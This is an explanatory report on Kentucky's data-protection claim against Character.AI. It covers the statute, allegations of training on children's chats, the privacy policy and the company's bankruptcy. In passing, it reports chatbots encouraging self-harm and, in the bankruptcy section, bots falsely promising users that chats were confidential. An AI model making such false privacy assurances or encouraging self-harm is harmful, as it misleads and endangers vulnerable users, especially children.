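# Kentucky's Data Protection Claim Against Character.AI

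## What is the lawsuit, and what law does its data claim rest on?

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc.* on 8 January 2026. The civil lawsuit is against Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, and the company's two founders. Most of the case concerns what the chatbots told children, but a smaller part concerns how the company handled what children told them. One of the five counts invokes the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act (the Data Protection Act), a general privacy statute that took effect on 1 January 2026.

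### The product and the parties

Character.AI is a website and mobile app where people chat with artificial characters. Some imitate celebrities or figures from films and children's television, and others are original. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible language, generates what the characters say. Users can create a character by supplying a name, a description and some sample dialogue, or talk to characters made by other users, according to paragraph 56 of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). When a user sends a message, the model predicts what the character would say next from the character's written definition and the chat history (paragraph 60). The product therefore uses the conversation to generate replies during the chat, separately from any later use the company makes of it.

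The web version opened to the public on or about 16 September 2022, and the phone apps followed in May 2023. Users could only type until the company added voice calls in June 2024. The app is free to download, and a $9.99 monthly subscription called C.AI+ adds extras such as longer memory for characters and early access to new features.

The Kentucky Attorney General says Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly active users (paragraph 3), and more than 100 million characters and 2 billion minutes of chatting a month (paragraph 56). The state took these numbers from a statistics website and a magazine article. None of them is a count of users in Kentucky.

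Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the founders of Character Technologies, had worked as engineers at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation that Google decided not to release at the time. Kentucky alleges that they knew of the safety concerns behind that decision and left to build something similar. The complaint's dates are not quite consistent. Paragraph 17 dates the company to 2021, while paragraphs 21 and 22 place the founders' departure from Google after a public controversy about LaMDA in June 2022. Shazeer was the company's chief executive and De Freitas its president. The state sues them personally on the theory that each directed, controlled or took part in the company's conduct.

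Neither founder runs Character.AI now. In *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters that Google licensed the company's technology and rehired both men in 2024. Google is not a defendant in Kentucky's suit, and a spokesperson told Reuters that Google had played no role in developing Character.AI's products.

### The case and its five counts

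The case is number 26-CI-00029 in the Franklin Circuit Court, the state trial court in Frankfort, Kentucky's capital, before Judge Phillip Shepherd. A private law firm, Motley Rice, represents the state alongside Coleman's own lawyers. They plead Kentucky law only and expressly disclaim any federal claim (paragraphs 47 to 49), with the evident aim of keeping the case out of federal court. The state asks for court orders against the company's practices, civil penalties, the surrender of profits and a jury trial. Its five counts are:

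1. Unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices, under Kentucky's Consumer Protection Act (paragraphs 115 to 128).
2. Unfair collection and exploitation of children's data, under the same Consumer Protection Act (paragraphs 129 to 135).
3. Violation of the Data Protection Act (paragraphs 136 to 139).
4. Violation of other Kentucky privacy protections, in two further statutes and the state constitution (paragraphs 140 to 144).
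5. Unjust enrichment, a common-law claim to recover gains that a defendant cannot fairly keep (paragraphs 145 to 151).

Users' data come up in all five counts. In the first, which is mainly about safety claims, the state also accuses the company of using people's chats without their consent for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model. Only the third count, the shortest, rests on the Data Protection Act. In it, the state asks for a declaration and an order governing future conduct.

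Many passages of the January filing were redacted. The company had given the attorney general internal documents under a confidentiality agreement, and the state had agreed to redact whatever the company marked confidential. Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026.

The Record's report *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* includes the company's first public response. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the allegations and regretted that the state had broken off months of talks by suing. The spokesperson also said the company had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chats for US users under 18, a change made in November 2025.

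### The Data Protection Act

A comprehensive privacy law gives a state's residents rights over the data that businesses hold about them, and places matching duties on businesses across most of the economy. Many older American privacy statutes cover only one kind of record, such as medical files, credit reports or driving licences. Kentucky's Act leaves those statutes in place, and its scope section, the Kentucky General Assembly's *Application*, exempts data that several of the federal ones already regulate. It also exempts whole classes of organisation, including banks, universities and nonprofits. The Act applies to other businesses that operate in Kentucky or aim products at its residents if they handle the personal data of at least 100,000 Kentucky consumers in a calendar year. The threshold falls to 25,000 for a business that earns more than half its revenue from selling personal data.

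The Act began as the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 15* (2024), introduced on 2 February 2024. The House approved it 92 to 0 on 20 February, according to the Kentucky House of Representatives' *Vote History* (2024). The Senate passed it with two small amendments on 11 March, and the House accepted them on 27 March. Governor Andy Beshear signed it on 4 April, according to LegiScan's *KY HB15* (2024), and businesses had until 1 January 2026 to prepare.

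The privacy-law blog Byte Back's *Kentucky Legislature Passes Consumer Data Privacy Bill* (2024) says the bill largely tracks the Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act and counts Kentucky as the fifteenth state to pass a law of this type. Virginia amended its act in 2024 to add provisions on children's data, but Kentucky did not copy them, so in a lawsuit about minors Coleman has to work with the older, more general version of the Virginia text.

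The Kentucky General Assembly has amended the Act twice since. House Bill 473, *An Act relating to consumer data privacy*, became law on 15 March 2025. It added exemptions for health data and revised the section on data protection impact assessments, in which a business weighs in writing the benefits of risky processing against the dangers to consumers. Businesses must complete an assessment for sensitive data, among other things, but only for processing activities that began on or after 1 June 2026.

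The second amendment, the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 692* (2026), which Beshear signed on 13 April 2026, covers smart televisions. From 1 July 2027, a business will need consent before it uses software that recognises the picture on the screen to collect data on what people watch. The Act's list of sensitive data is unchanged in the 2027 version of the Kentucky General Assembly's *Definitions for KRS 367.3611 to 367.3629*. The consent rule is instead a separate business duty in the 2027 version of the Kentucky General Assembly's *Limitations on the collection and use of personal data by a controller*. The legislature's web page still summarises the broader bill as introduced, which would have added viewing data to the sensitive data list. Neither amendment altered the rule on children's data.

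The current version of the Kentucky General Assembly's *Definitions for KRS 367.3611 to 367.3629* (KRS stands for Kentucky Revised Statutes) defines the key terms in the data claim. A *consumer* is a Kentucky resident acting as a private individual rather than for a business or employer. The definition has no minimum age, so it includes children. A *controller* is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. *Personal data* is any information that is linked or reasonably linkable to an identified or identifiable person. It excludes publicly available information and data that nobody can reasonably trace back to a person or their device.

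*Processing* is any operation on personal data, including collecting, storing, analysing, disclosing and deleting. Keeping a chat log that contains personal data is processing, and so is training a model on it. *Consent* is a clear affirmative act by which a consumer freely gives specific, informed and unambiguous agreement.

For most personal data, though, a controller does not need consent. The Kentucky General Assembly's current *Limitations on the collection and use of personal data by a controller* requires it to publish a clear privacy notice, collect only what is reasonably necessary for its disclosed purposes, and keep the data secure. Consumers may ask to see, correct, delete or copy their data, and may opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling used in major decisions, such as those on credit or housing. A controller needs consent when the data are sensitive,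 or when it wants to use data for a purpose that is neither reasonably necessary to nor compatible with the disclosed ones.

The Act gives extra protection to sensitive data, which include personal data collected from a "known child". The controller must handle that child's data in accordance with the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), as the Kentucky statute has no consent procedure of its own for such data.

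COPPA governs the online collection of personal information from children under 13. In general, if a service is directed to these children, or its operator actually knows that a user is under 13, the operator must notify a parent and obtain verifiable parental consent before collecting the child's information. Consent is verifiable if the method used to obtain it is reasonably designed to show that the person giving it is the parent.

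Kentucky's legislators also adopted COPPA's definition of a child as someone under 13. A controller that meets COPPA's parental consent requirements also meets any parental consent requirement under the Kentucky Act. Users aged 13 or older get the same protection as adults.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The law firm Thompson Hine's *Kentucky Poised to Enact Consumer Data Protection Law* noted before the governor signed the bill that it creates no private right of action, so a parent who believes a company has misused a child's chats cannot sue under it. The parent can instead complain to the state's Office of Data Privacy. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's public guide, *Rights of Kentuckians under the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act*, that office notifies a business of a violation, and the business then has a 30-day cure period to correct it. If the business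 does not correct it, the state can sue for up to $7,500 per violation.

### Two Kentucky laws with nearly the same name

The first two counts are brought under the Kentucky Consumer Protection Act (KCPA), an older statute separate from the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act (KCDPA). Both laws are in chapter 367 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes. The KCPA begins at KRS 367.110 and the KCDPA at KRS 367.3611.

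The Consumer Protection Act broadly bans "unfair, false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade, and it covers a business's handling of data only so far as that handling was unfair or deceptive. Unlike the other statute, it has no special terms such as "controller" and "processing", and no age threshold at 13. It was also in force throughout Character.AI's existence, so the state can use it against conduct going back to 2022. The penalty is lower, at up to $2,000 for each wilful violation, with up to $25,000 for each breach of an injunction, as the Kentucky Attorney General sets out in paragraph 117.

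News coverage has confused the claims under the Data Protection Act with those under the older Consumer Protection Act. The Record introduced the Data Protection Act and its protections for children under 13, then immediately quoted an allegation that the defendants "concealed material facts" about their use of children's data. That quotation comes from paragraph 123, in the first count, and alleges deception under the Consumer Protection Act. A second quotation, about children who were "induced to disclose" personal information, comes from paragraph 132, in the second count, which is also under the Consumer Protection Act. A reader would naturally take both quotations for the substance of the Data Protection Act claim, but they belong to counts that could survive even if the court threw that claim out.

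### Timeline

- **27 March 2024:** Kentucky's legislature gives final passage to House Bill 15. The governor signs it on 4 April.
- **15 March 2025:** The first amendment, on health data and impact assessments, becomes law.
- **24 November 2025:** The date set by Character Technologies for ending open-ended chats for users under 18.
- **1 January 2026:** The Data Protection Act takes effect.
- **8 January 2026:** Coleman sues Character Technologies, Shazeer and De Freitas.
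- **13 April 2026:** The governor signs the second amendment, on smart televisions.
- **7 October 2026:** Coleman files the unredacted complaint.
- **12 October 2026:** Character Technologies files in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a company keeps operating under a court's supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) it cites "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".
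- **14 October 2026:** Forty attorneys general ask the bankruptcy court for privacy and safety protections in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).
- **4 November 2026:** The court approves the bidding rules. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) puts the sale hearing on 3 and 4 December.
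- **2 December 2026:** The company names the winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026): Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC for the platform, at over $32 million, and a Disney affiliate for a licence and certain other assets, at $20 million.
- **7 and 8 December 2026:** The new dates for the hearing on whether to approve the sales, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

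## What does Kentucky say the company did with users' conversations?

Kentucky alleges that Character Technologies built chatbots that led children to confide in them, stored what the children typed, and used it to train its language model and earn subscription revenue. The company allegedly did this without parents' consent and without disclosing the training. The Kentucky Attorney General makes these allegations across the complaint's section on jurisdiction, the opening of the factual allegations, and the counts.

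### How the chatbots draw out personal information

In paragraph 52 of its complaint, Kentucky calls Character.AI a "defective and inherently dangerous technology" that gets users to divulge "their most private thoughts and emotions". The Record quoted the passage in its first report on the case, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz repeated it in a summary for clients. The sentence covers users of every age. It is part of an argument that the product is defective and is not about storing conversations or training on them.

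The second count describes how the company allegedly drew personal information out of children. Kentucky alleges that the company knew its product would attract children, including some under 13, and gave its chatbots a manner that simulates friendship, empathy and trust (paragraph 130). It also alleges that the company had no effective age check or parental consent procedure to keep the youngest out (paragraph 131), and that children disclosed their names, ages, preferences, feelings and health over long conversations (paragraph 132). The count does not quote any child's disclosure.

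To explain why a young person might confide in a chatbot, the state quotes a 2025 health advisory from the American Psychological Association (paragraph 68). The advisory warned that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a bot's accuracy and intent, and that they are likely to trust characters that present themselves as friends or mentors.

The complaint also cites two surveys from 2025. One, by the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, and the state describes 52% of those teenagers as regular users (paragraph 98). In the same survey, 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support (paragraph 74), and more than a third chose them over people for serious conversations (paragraph 100). The other survey, by the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that 38% of students thought it was easier to talk to AI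 than to their parents.

These figures make it plausible that teenagers tell chatbots private things, but they measure use and attitudes, and the complaint gives no sample size for either survey. They also cover AI in general, with no separate result for Character.AI. The Common Sense figures are for teenagers, so they are weak evidence about children under 13, the only minors who get extra protection under the Data Protection Act.

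The company's bankruptcy has produced more direct evidence of how the product invites disclosure. The Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy cases asked the court to protect users' data, and its filing includes a Character.AI chatbot's reply to a user who asked about privacy. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chatbot called the chat a "safe, confidential space" and promised that nothing would be shared without the user's permission. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar result from a test by two consumer groups, in which a character posing as a therapist promised that everything would stay "just between you and me".

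A language model generated both promises, and neither describes what the company did with chats, but a child could still have relied on them. The public text of Kentucky's January complaint contains no such promise, although one would have fit its deception claim well.

### What the company allegedly kept and used

Kentucky alleges in paragraph 36 that the company collects, stores and processes state residents' "chat content, declared ages, and session metrics" for analytics, personalisation and monetisation. Session metrics are measurements of use, such as how long a visit lasts. The state makes this allegation to show that a Kentucky court has power over a California company, since continuously collecting residents' data is a form of doing business in the state. It also alleges in paragraph 32 that the company breaks down its usage figures by age group, including declared minors and children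 under 13.

How the product works supports much of this, since Character.AI generates its replies from the chat history. In March 2025 the company introduced a report for parents that lists a teenager's average daily time on the service, the characters they talk to most, and the time spent with each (paragraph 111). To produce that report, the company must keep session records for individual accounts.

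The sale proposed in the bankruptcy covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), a blog report on an objection by state attorneys general. Smalley reported that, according to the Justice Department filing, 12 million people worldwide now use the service each month, well below the 20 million in Kentucky's complaint, and customers typically spend two hours a day on it. Coleman told reporters that "tens of thousands" of Kentuckians actively use Character.AI, including thousands under 18, according to the public radio station WKMS (2026).

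In its main allegation about use, in paragraph 133, Kentucky says the company analysed and monetised the content of children's conversations, including "engagement metrics, behavioral cues, and emotional disclosures", to train its model and generate subscription revenue. The state argues that the chats improved the model, and that the better model helped to sell subscriptions. It does not accuse the company of selling the chats. In paragraph 149, it says users supplied both a "monetizable audience" and sensitive personal data. It does not estimate how much revenue the training produced, which could matter when it asks the company to hand over its gains.

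In the first count, Kentucky alleges that the company fine-tuned its model by "retroactively repurposing user data" (paragraph 122) and concealed that it used children's data in this way (paragraph 123). The state calls the practice "unconsented 'participatory finetuning'" without defining the phrase or citing a source for it. The participants are presumably the users, whose conversations become training material.

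The word "retroactively" narrows the claim by implying that the company collected chats to run the service and only later used them for training. If users had known about the training and agreed to it when they signed up, the accusation would be hard to sustain. The timing of the company's disclosures therefore matters, but the complaint gives no dates for the training.

Kentucky also alleges in the fourth count that the company stored children's chat logs and health-related statements without "sufficient security controls" (paragraph 141). The count does not describe a data breach or identify a missing control.

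### How chat logs improve a language model

Generating a reply does not change the model, but training on the conversation changes it for every user. Kentucky does not describe Character Technologies' own training procedure, but developers usually work in the following stages.

The service saves each message and reply, along with signs of how the user reacted. These may include a rating, a request for a different reply, or the moment the user left.

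Developers filter chat logs to remove spam, duplicates and text they do not want the model to imitate. They may also remove names, phone numbers and other identifiers. Character Technologies says it takes steps to remove personal information before training, according to the privacy company DeleteMe. Software can find phone numbers fairly reliably, but it has more trouble with details that could identify a child without her name, such as what she says over several weeks about her school, her parents' divorce and her illness.

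In fine-tuning, the training program gives the model part of a logged conversation, and the model estimates the probability of each possible next word. The program compares this estimate with the word that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that word more likely. For example, if a user writes about a bad day at school and the logged reply begins with "sorry", the adjustment might raise the model's probability for that word from 2% to 2.1%. Over millions of adjustments, the model's output takes on the style and patterns of the selected conversations.

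Developers also train on comparisons between replies. If the logs record which of two replies users preferred, developers can train a second model to predict those preferences and score new replies. They can then train the main model to produce high-scoring replies, or have the service generate several replies and display the highest-scoring one. Anthropic says it refines its Claude models with "carefully prepared examples" and with people's feedback and ratings.

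The state mentions engagement metrics and behavioural cues alongside the text of the chats because developers can use them to rank replies. If a developer treats a longer session as a sign of a better reply, the model learns to write replies that keep people talking. In paragraph 92, Kentucky cites Mitch Prinstein of the University of North Carolina, who said on *60 Minutes* that AI's flattering design exploits children's vulnerabilities and uses their data to keep them engaged. This is expert opinion about the design of such products and does not establish which signals Character Technologies used in training.

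Removing one child's data after training is difficult because the conversation isn't stored in one place in the model. Training on a conversation slightly changes a vast number of parameters, which millions of other conversations also change. Anthropic says its models "do not store text like a database" and cannot look up their original training data. Deleting the chat from Character.AI's servers therefore does not change the trained model.

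The model may still contain information about the child. Jones cites a warning from European data protection authorities that models can retain personal information from their training data, and that others can sometimes recover it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the child's chats, but this is expensive and requires the developer to know which chats it used. Researchers are working on cheaper "unlearning" methods that try to cancel the influence of particular data, but it is hard to prove that these methods have removed all of it.

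Regulators have sometimes required companies to destroy the model instead. Jones cites a 2022 order that the Federal Trade Commission obtained against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. The companies had to destroy specified children's data and any algorithms built with personal information that Kurbo had collected from children under 13. An order against the photo app company Everalbum also required it to destroy models built with users' biometric data.

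Character Technologies may have records that could help show whether it trained on children's chats, and on what terms. According to filings by other states that Jones summarises, the company told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where the transferred training data for each model came from, and of the consents and policies that applied.

### What the privacy policy says

The company's privacy policy explicitly allows it to train on chats, at least in the 2025 and 2026 versions. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, summarises a version dated 27 August 2025 and quotes one dated 5 May 2026. Terms.Law, a legal commentary site, reviewed the July 2026 version. BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?* covers the settings available to users. The table compares their accounts with Kentucky's allegations.

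| Subject | Kentucky's allegation | The company's policy and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Chats, declared ages and session metrics (paragraph 36) | The company collects chats, voice recordings and sensitive information inferred about users (ConductAtlas) |
| Training | The company trained on users' chats without consent and concealed its use of children's data (paragraphs 122 and 123) | The company may train its models on chats and voice recordings (ConductAtlas) |
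| Advertising | None | The company may use personal data for targeted advertising (ConductAtlas) |
| Refusing training | The company did not obtain consent (paragraph 122) | Only users in the European Economic Area and the UK have a documented opt-out setting (BAA Atlas) |
| Deletion | None | Users can request deletion, but the company may keep data for legal and security reasons, along with popular characters (Terms.Law) |

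The policy makes the concealment claim harder to prove for the period from August 2025 onward. Kentucky accuses the company of failing to disclose that it used children's data for training, but does not quote the privacy policy anywhere in the public complaint. Kentucky could still argue that a clause in a long legal document does not inform a 12-year-old or a parent who has never seen it. Telling users about a practice also does not prove that they consented to it.

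The state may have a better case for earlier years, depending on what the policy said then. In a filing, the Justice Department has asked the company to put earlier versions of the policy on the record and explain how it told users about changes, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026).

According to ConductAtlas, the May 2026 version of the policy acknowledges that people may reveal their race, religion or sexual orientation, but asks them not to include "any sensitive personal information" in their interactions. That request is hard to reconcile with a product whose characters act as friends, partners and therapists. Terms.Law similarly notes that a companion chatbot invites disclosures about feelings, relationships, health and identity that people would never type into a search engine. The policy allows the company to draw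 inferences from these messages and use them for training, like any other content.

A Kentucky user who objected to training had few options. Users in Europe and the UK can switch off a setting called "Improve the Model for Everyone", though the company may still use their data for other improvements to the service. BAA Atlas and DeleteMe both describe this opt-out as limited to Europe and the UK. BAA Atlas says users elsewhere have to rely on their rights under local law or delete their accounts.

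Users can ask the company to erase their personal data through its support page or by email, subject to the exceptions in the table. The company may keep a user's public characters running after the account is gone, according to ConductAtlas. A character's description can contain personal details if a child based it on a friend or on themselves. The terms of service give users one year to bring a legal claim and send disputes to private arbitration unless the user has opted out, according to Terms.Law.

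The policy is less clear about passing chats to another company. Smalley reported that the Justice Department office called it "ambiguous" and said it suggests the company can sell at least some users' chat histories.

### How other AI companies use chats

Training on users' conversations is common among the largest AI developers. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study led by Jennifer King of Stanford University, examined the privacy policies of six US companies that run chatbots. All six appeared to use chats for training by default, and some kept them indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's data in training.

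The researchers relied on what the six companies had published, so they could establish what the policies permit but could not observe the training. Character Technologies was not one of the six, so the study is not evidence about that company's practice. It does make Kentucky's account more believable, because the practice is common in the industry.

Some companies let users opt out of training and others do not, according to Stanford University (2025). Anthropic, for example, changed its terms in 2025 so that it trains on consumers' chats with Claude unless they opt out. By that comparison, Character Technologies gave its American users less control than some larger developers did. King advised people who share sensitive information with a leading chatbot to assume that the company may collect it and use it for training.

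### The evidence behind the allegations

Kentucky says its complaint is based partly on the company's confidential documents, but most of the paragraphs about data do not show which facts came from them. Paragraphs 32, 36, 122 to 124, 130 to 133, 141, 148 and 149 have no footnotes, although the state footnotes many other claims. Kentucky may have internal documents about training that it chose not to cite, or it may have inferred the practice from the company's policy and how such products usually work.

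The claims about collection probably have the firmest support in the company's records. The state blacked out paragraph 33 in January. That paragraph follows the allegation that the company tracks usage by age group, and the next one refers to "those accounts" and to the company's user databases, so the hidden text probably contained user numbers. The other redactions were in passages on access by minors and the product's popularity (paragraphs 64 to 66), harmful chats (70 to 73), and complaints and correspondence (108 to 110).

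The paragraphs accusing the company of training on chats had no redactions, so the October unsealing revealed nothing new in them. Press coverage also suggests that the unredacted version added nothing new about data. Horwitz described examples of harmful replies and a user's email to the company's help centre, and Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, covered the same material. Neither mentioned data use.

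According to Jones, Character.AI acknowledges in its published training documentation that it uses people's interactions to train its models and that the data may contain personal information. The disagreement is therefore likely to be about whose chats it used, when, and with what permission. Public evidence does not yet show that the training data included conversations with Kentucky children under 13. Jones notes that a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old Florida user was settled without resolving whether the company had trained on his chats.

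Character Technologies has said little in public about Kentucky's data allegations. In its January statement, reported by WKMS, the company promised to "continue to defend our technology and our commitment to user safety" but did not address the use of chats for training. It has since argued in its bankruptcy case that its privacy policy already permits it to transfer user data, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

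## What does the data protection count claim, and what must the state prove?

In the third of its five counts, Kentucky claims that Character Technologies will violate the Data Protection Act if it continues to collect and use children's data without their parents' consent. The state does not directly accuse the company of past violations, and it seeks no penalty under the Act. The count does not state how many users the company has in Kentucky, although the Act covers only businesses above a certain size. It also does not mention the written notice that the attorney general must send before suing.

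### The text of the count

Count III takes up four of the complaint's 151 paragraphs. Its heading ends with "Declaratory and Prospective Relief". A declaratory judgment is a court's binding statement of the parties' rights and duties, and prospective relief is an order about future conduct.

Paragraph 136 incorporates every earlier allegation, so the state can rely on facts from the rest of the complaint. In paragraph 137, the Kentucky Attorney General says the Act treats personal data from known children under 13 as sensitive data that requires parental consent. In paragraph 138, the state alleges that the defendants' "ongoing collection and processing of minors' personal data", without verifiable parental consent or adequate disclosures, "will violate the KCDPA upon its effective date". In paragraph 139, it asks the court to declare that the conduct will violate the Act "if continued",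 and to forbid further violations.

The future tense is odd, because the Act had already been in force for eight days. The state probably drafted the count in 2025 and did not update it, since most of the web sources in the complaint's footnotes were accessed in November 2025. In an accompanying motion, the same lawyers wrote in the present tense that the company's collection of minors' data "is violative of" the Act.

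Outside accounts also describe the claim as alleging existing violations. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* describes the case as the attorney general's first lawsuit for violations of the Act. A local television report, WNKY's *AG Coleman sues AI chatbot company in relation to child safety*, lists the Act among the laws the state says the company "has violated". The timing of the alleged violations affects whether the state had to give notice before suing and whether a court can rule on the claim yet.

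Paragraph 138 refers to "minors", which normally means everyone under 18, but the only rule the state describes protects children under 13. The phrase "adequate disclosures" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the notice COPPA requires a company to give parents or the privacy notice the Act requires for all consumers. The state cites COPPA and the Act's definitions, but not KRS 367.3617, which sets out a controller's duties and is the section the company would violate.

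The count omits several of those duties. One of them, the consent rule for new and incompatible purposes, protects users of every age. It would fit the state's allegation, in the first count, that the company repurposed chats for training. By pleading this rule, Kentucky could have sought protection for teenagers' chats without proving that anyone was under 13. The count also omits the Act's limits on unnecessary collection and its security requirement.

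The complaint's final list of requested relief has ten items, and none mentions the Data Protection Act. One item requests an order against violations of the "KCPA", the older Consumer Protection Act, but the state may have meant "KCDPA", because the previous item already covers deceptive and unfair practices. The omission probably does little harm, since paragraph 139 contains its own request and the list ends with general requests for any other appropriate relief. Under Kentucky's Civil Rule 54.03, a court also grants a winning party the relief it is entitled to, even if the party did not request it, unless the defendant failed to appear and lost by default.

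### What a violation requires

The elements of a violation are spread across the Act's sections on scope, definitions, controllers' duties and enforcement. The table compares these elements with the complaint.

| What the state must show | What the complaint contains | Pleaded? |
|---|---|---|
| The company does business in Kentucky or aims products at its residents | A nationwide app with Kentucky users and paid subscriptions (paragraphs 29 to 37) | Yes |
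| The company handles the data of at least 100,000 Kentucky consumers in a calendar year | User databases that must include Kentuckians (paragraph 34), but no state total | No |
| The company is a controller | Collection of chats for the company's own analytics and monetisation (paragraph 36), without the word "controller" | In substance |
| The data came from a known child | Tracking of users under 13 (paragraph 32) and children's disclosures (paragraph 132), but no identified Kentucky child | In part |
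| The company processed the data on or after 1 January 2026 | "Ongoing" collection (paragraph 138), but no example from 2026 | In part |
| The company lacked the parental consent that COPPA requires | No effective consent procedure (paragraph 131) and no consent obtained (paragraph 138) | Yes |
| The attorney general gave 30 days' written notice before suing | Nothing | No |

Notice is a condition for suing rather than part of the violation, but a missing notice could still defeat the claim. The other gaps may be less serious at this stage because Kentucky's civil rules require a short and plain statement of the claim, and a plaintiff can gather evidence later. But the state will eventually need that evidence, and the company holds most of it.

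The latest dated event in the complaint is a *60 Minutes* broadcast on 7 December 2025 (paragraph 92). The program's researchers signed up with a false age and reached the chatbots after the company had announced its new restrictions. This suggests that children could still reach them, but it is poor evidence for Count III, because the company can say it did not know the age of a child who lied about it.

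The complaint is also inconsistent about what the company knew. The state alleges in paragraph 32 that the company tracks usage by children under 13, but suggests in paragraph 113 that the company does not know which of its users are minors. Both could be true if some children gave their real ages and others did not, but only the children who gave their real ages clearly help the state's case.

Count III is weakest against the two founders. The Act applies to "persons", which can include individuals, and the state accuses all the defendants together. But neither founder still runs the company, so an order about its future data handling would have little effect on them.

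### Does the company handle enough Kentuckians' data?

The Kentucky General Assembly set two coverage thresholds. The lower one, 25,000 consumers, applies only to businesses that earn most of their revenue from selling personal data. It is unlikely to help the state, which does not accuse the company of selling data. The state therefore needs to show that the company meets the higher threshold of 100,000 consumers, counting only Kentucky residents.

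Coleman's public figure of "tens of thousands" of active Kentucky users is below that number. Coleman's office told WNKY that the true number could be higher because the platform did not verify ages. Counting users who lied about their age might raise the number of minors, but not the total, which already includes them.

The Act, however, counts consumers whose data a business controls or processes, whether or not they are active users, and processing includes storage. A Kentuckian who opened an account in 2023 and never came back still counts in 2026 if the company keeps the account's data. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that the company stores every exchange on its servers.

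Some user figures from the unredacted complaint have become public through the bankruptcy case. In October 2026, a group of state attorneys general cited the complaint in a court notice, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises. The company's records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts created by 13 March 2025, including more than 2.1 million with a declared age under 18. These numbers probably fill the January redactions in paragraph 33 or paragraphs 64 to 66. They do not include a total for Kentucky or for children under 13.

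Kentucky has about 4.6 million of the country's 340 million people, or 1.35%. If its residents opened accounts at the national rate, they would hold roughly 292,000 of the 21.6 million accounts nationwide, nearly three times the 100,000 threshold. By the same rough estimate, about 28,000 Kentucky accounts would have a declared age under 18. Kentucky would fall below the threshold only if it had less than 0.46% of the accounts, about a third of its share of the population.

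This estimate counts accounts rather than people, though, and the complaint itself says a minor could easily open a second account to get around parental controls (paragraph 112). If the average user had two accounts, the estimate would fall to about 146,000 people. If the company had also erased a third of those people's data, about 97,000 would remain, just under the threshold. But the estimate also leaves out everyone who joined after March 2025 and people who visited the website without an account, whose device identifiers may be personal data.

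Stored accounts therefore make coverage likely but do not prove it. The company could settle the question by counting the accounts it can link to Kentucky through billing records, location data or internet addresses. The Kentucky Legislature's *Enforcement authority of Attorney General* (2024) lets the attorney general demand such information from any business he believes is violating or about to violate the Act. He can also request it as evidence in the lawsuit.

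The law firm Lewis Rice's *KCDPA QuickReferenceGuide* (2024) applies the threshold to the preceding calendar year, but the Act's wording is only "during a calendar year". The choice of year could matter if the threshold counted only active users, because Kentucky sued eight days into 2026. It makes little difference if stored accounts count, because the company held most of the same data on 31 December and 1 January.

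### The 30-day notice

Before the attorney general brings "any action for violation" of the Act, he must give the business 30 days' written notice naming the provisions he says it has violated or is violating. He cannot sue for damages if, within those 30 days, the business corrects the violation and confirms in writing that it has done so and that no further violations will occur. He can sue for damages if the business continues the violation or breaks its written promise.

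The Act does not define a cure. To cure a violation involving a child's chats, a business might delete the chats, close the account, or obtain a parent's consent for future use. It is less clear how a business could cure having already trained a model on them. The cure rule has no expiry date, and the Kentucky Legislature's *Kentucky Revised Statutes* (2026) lists only one version of it, so the amendments of 2025 and 2026 did not change it.

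No notice to Character Technologies is on the public record. The complaint does not mention one or include the general statement, common in such cases, that the plaintiff has met all conditions for suing. Troutman Pepper Locke noted that the complaint does not address notice. The company and the state had been in talks for months, but talks are not enough unless the state also sent a written notice identifying specific provisions. The state may have sent one, since the Act does not require the attorney general to publish it.

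However, it is hard to see how the state could have given valid notice in time. It had to send the notice by 9 December 2025 for 30 days to pass before 8 January 2026. The Act was not yet in force on 9 December, so no business could have been violating it. A notice sent on 1 January would have given the company until 31 January to respond.

Kentucky may not have needed to give notice if the rule doesn't cover claims about future violations. The wording gives this argument some support. The notice must identify provisions that the attorney general alleges "have been or are being violated", and in Count III the state alleges only that the company will violate the Act. Curing a violation also blocks only an action for damages, and the state seeks none. On this reading, the 30 days protect a business from paying damages for a mistake it promptly corrects, and the company loses nothing if a court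 tells it in advance what the law requires.

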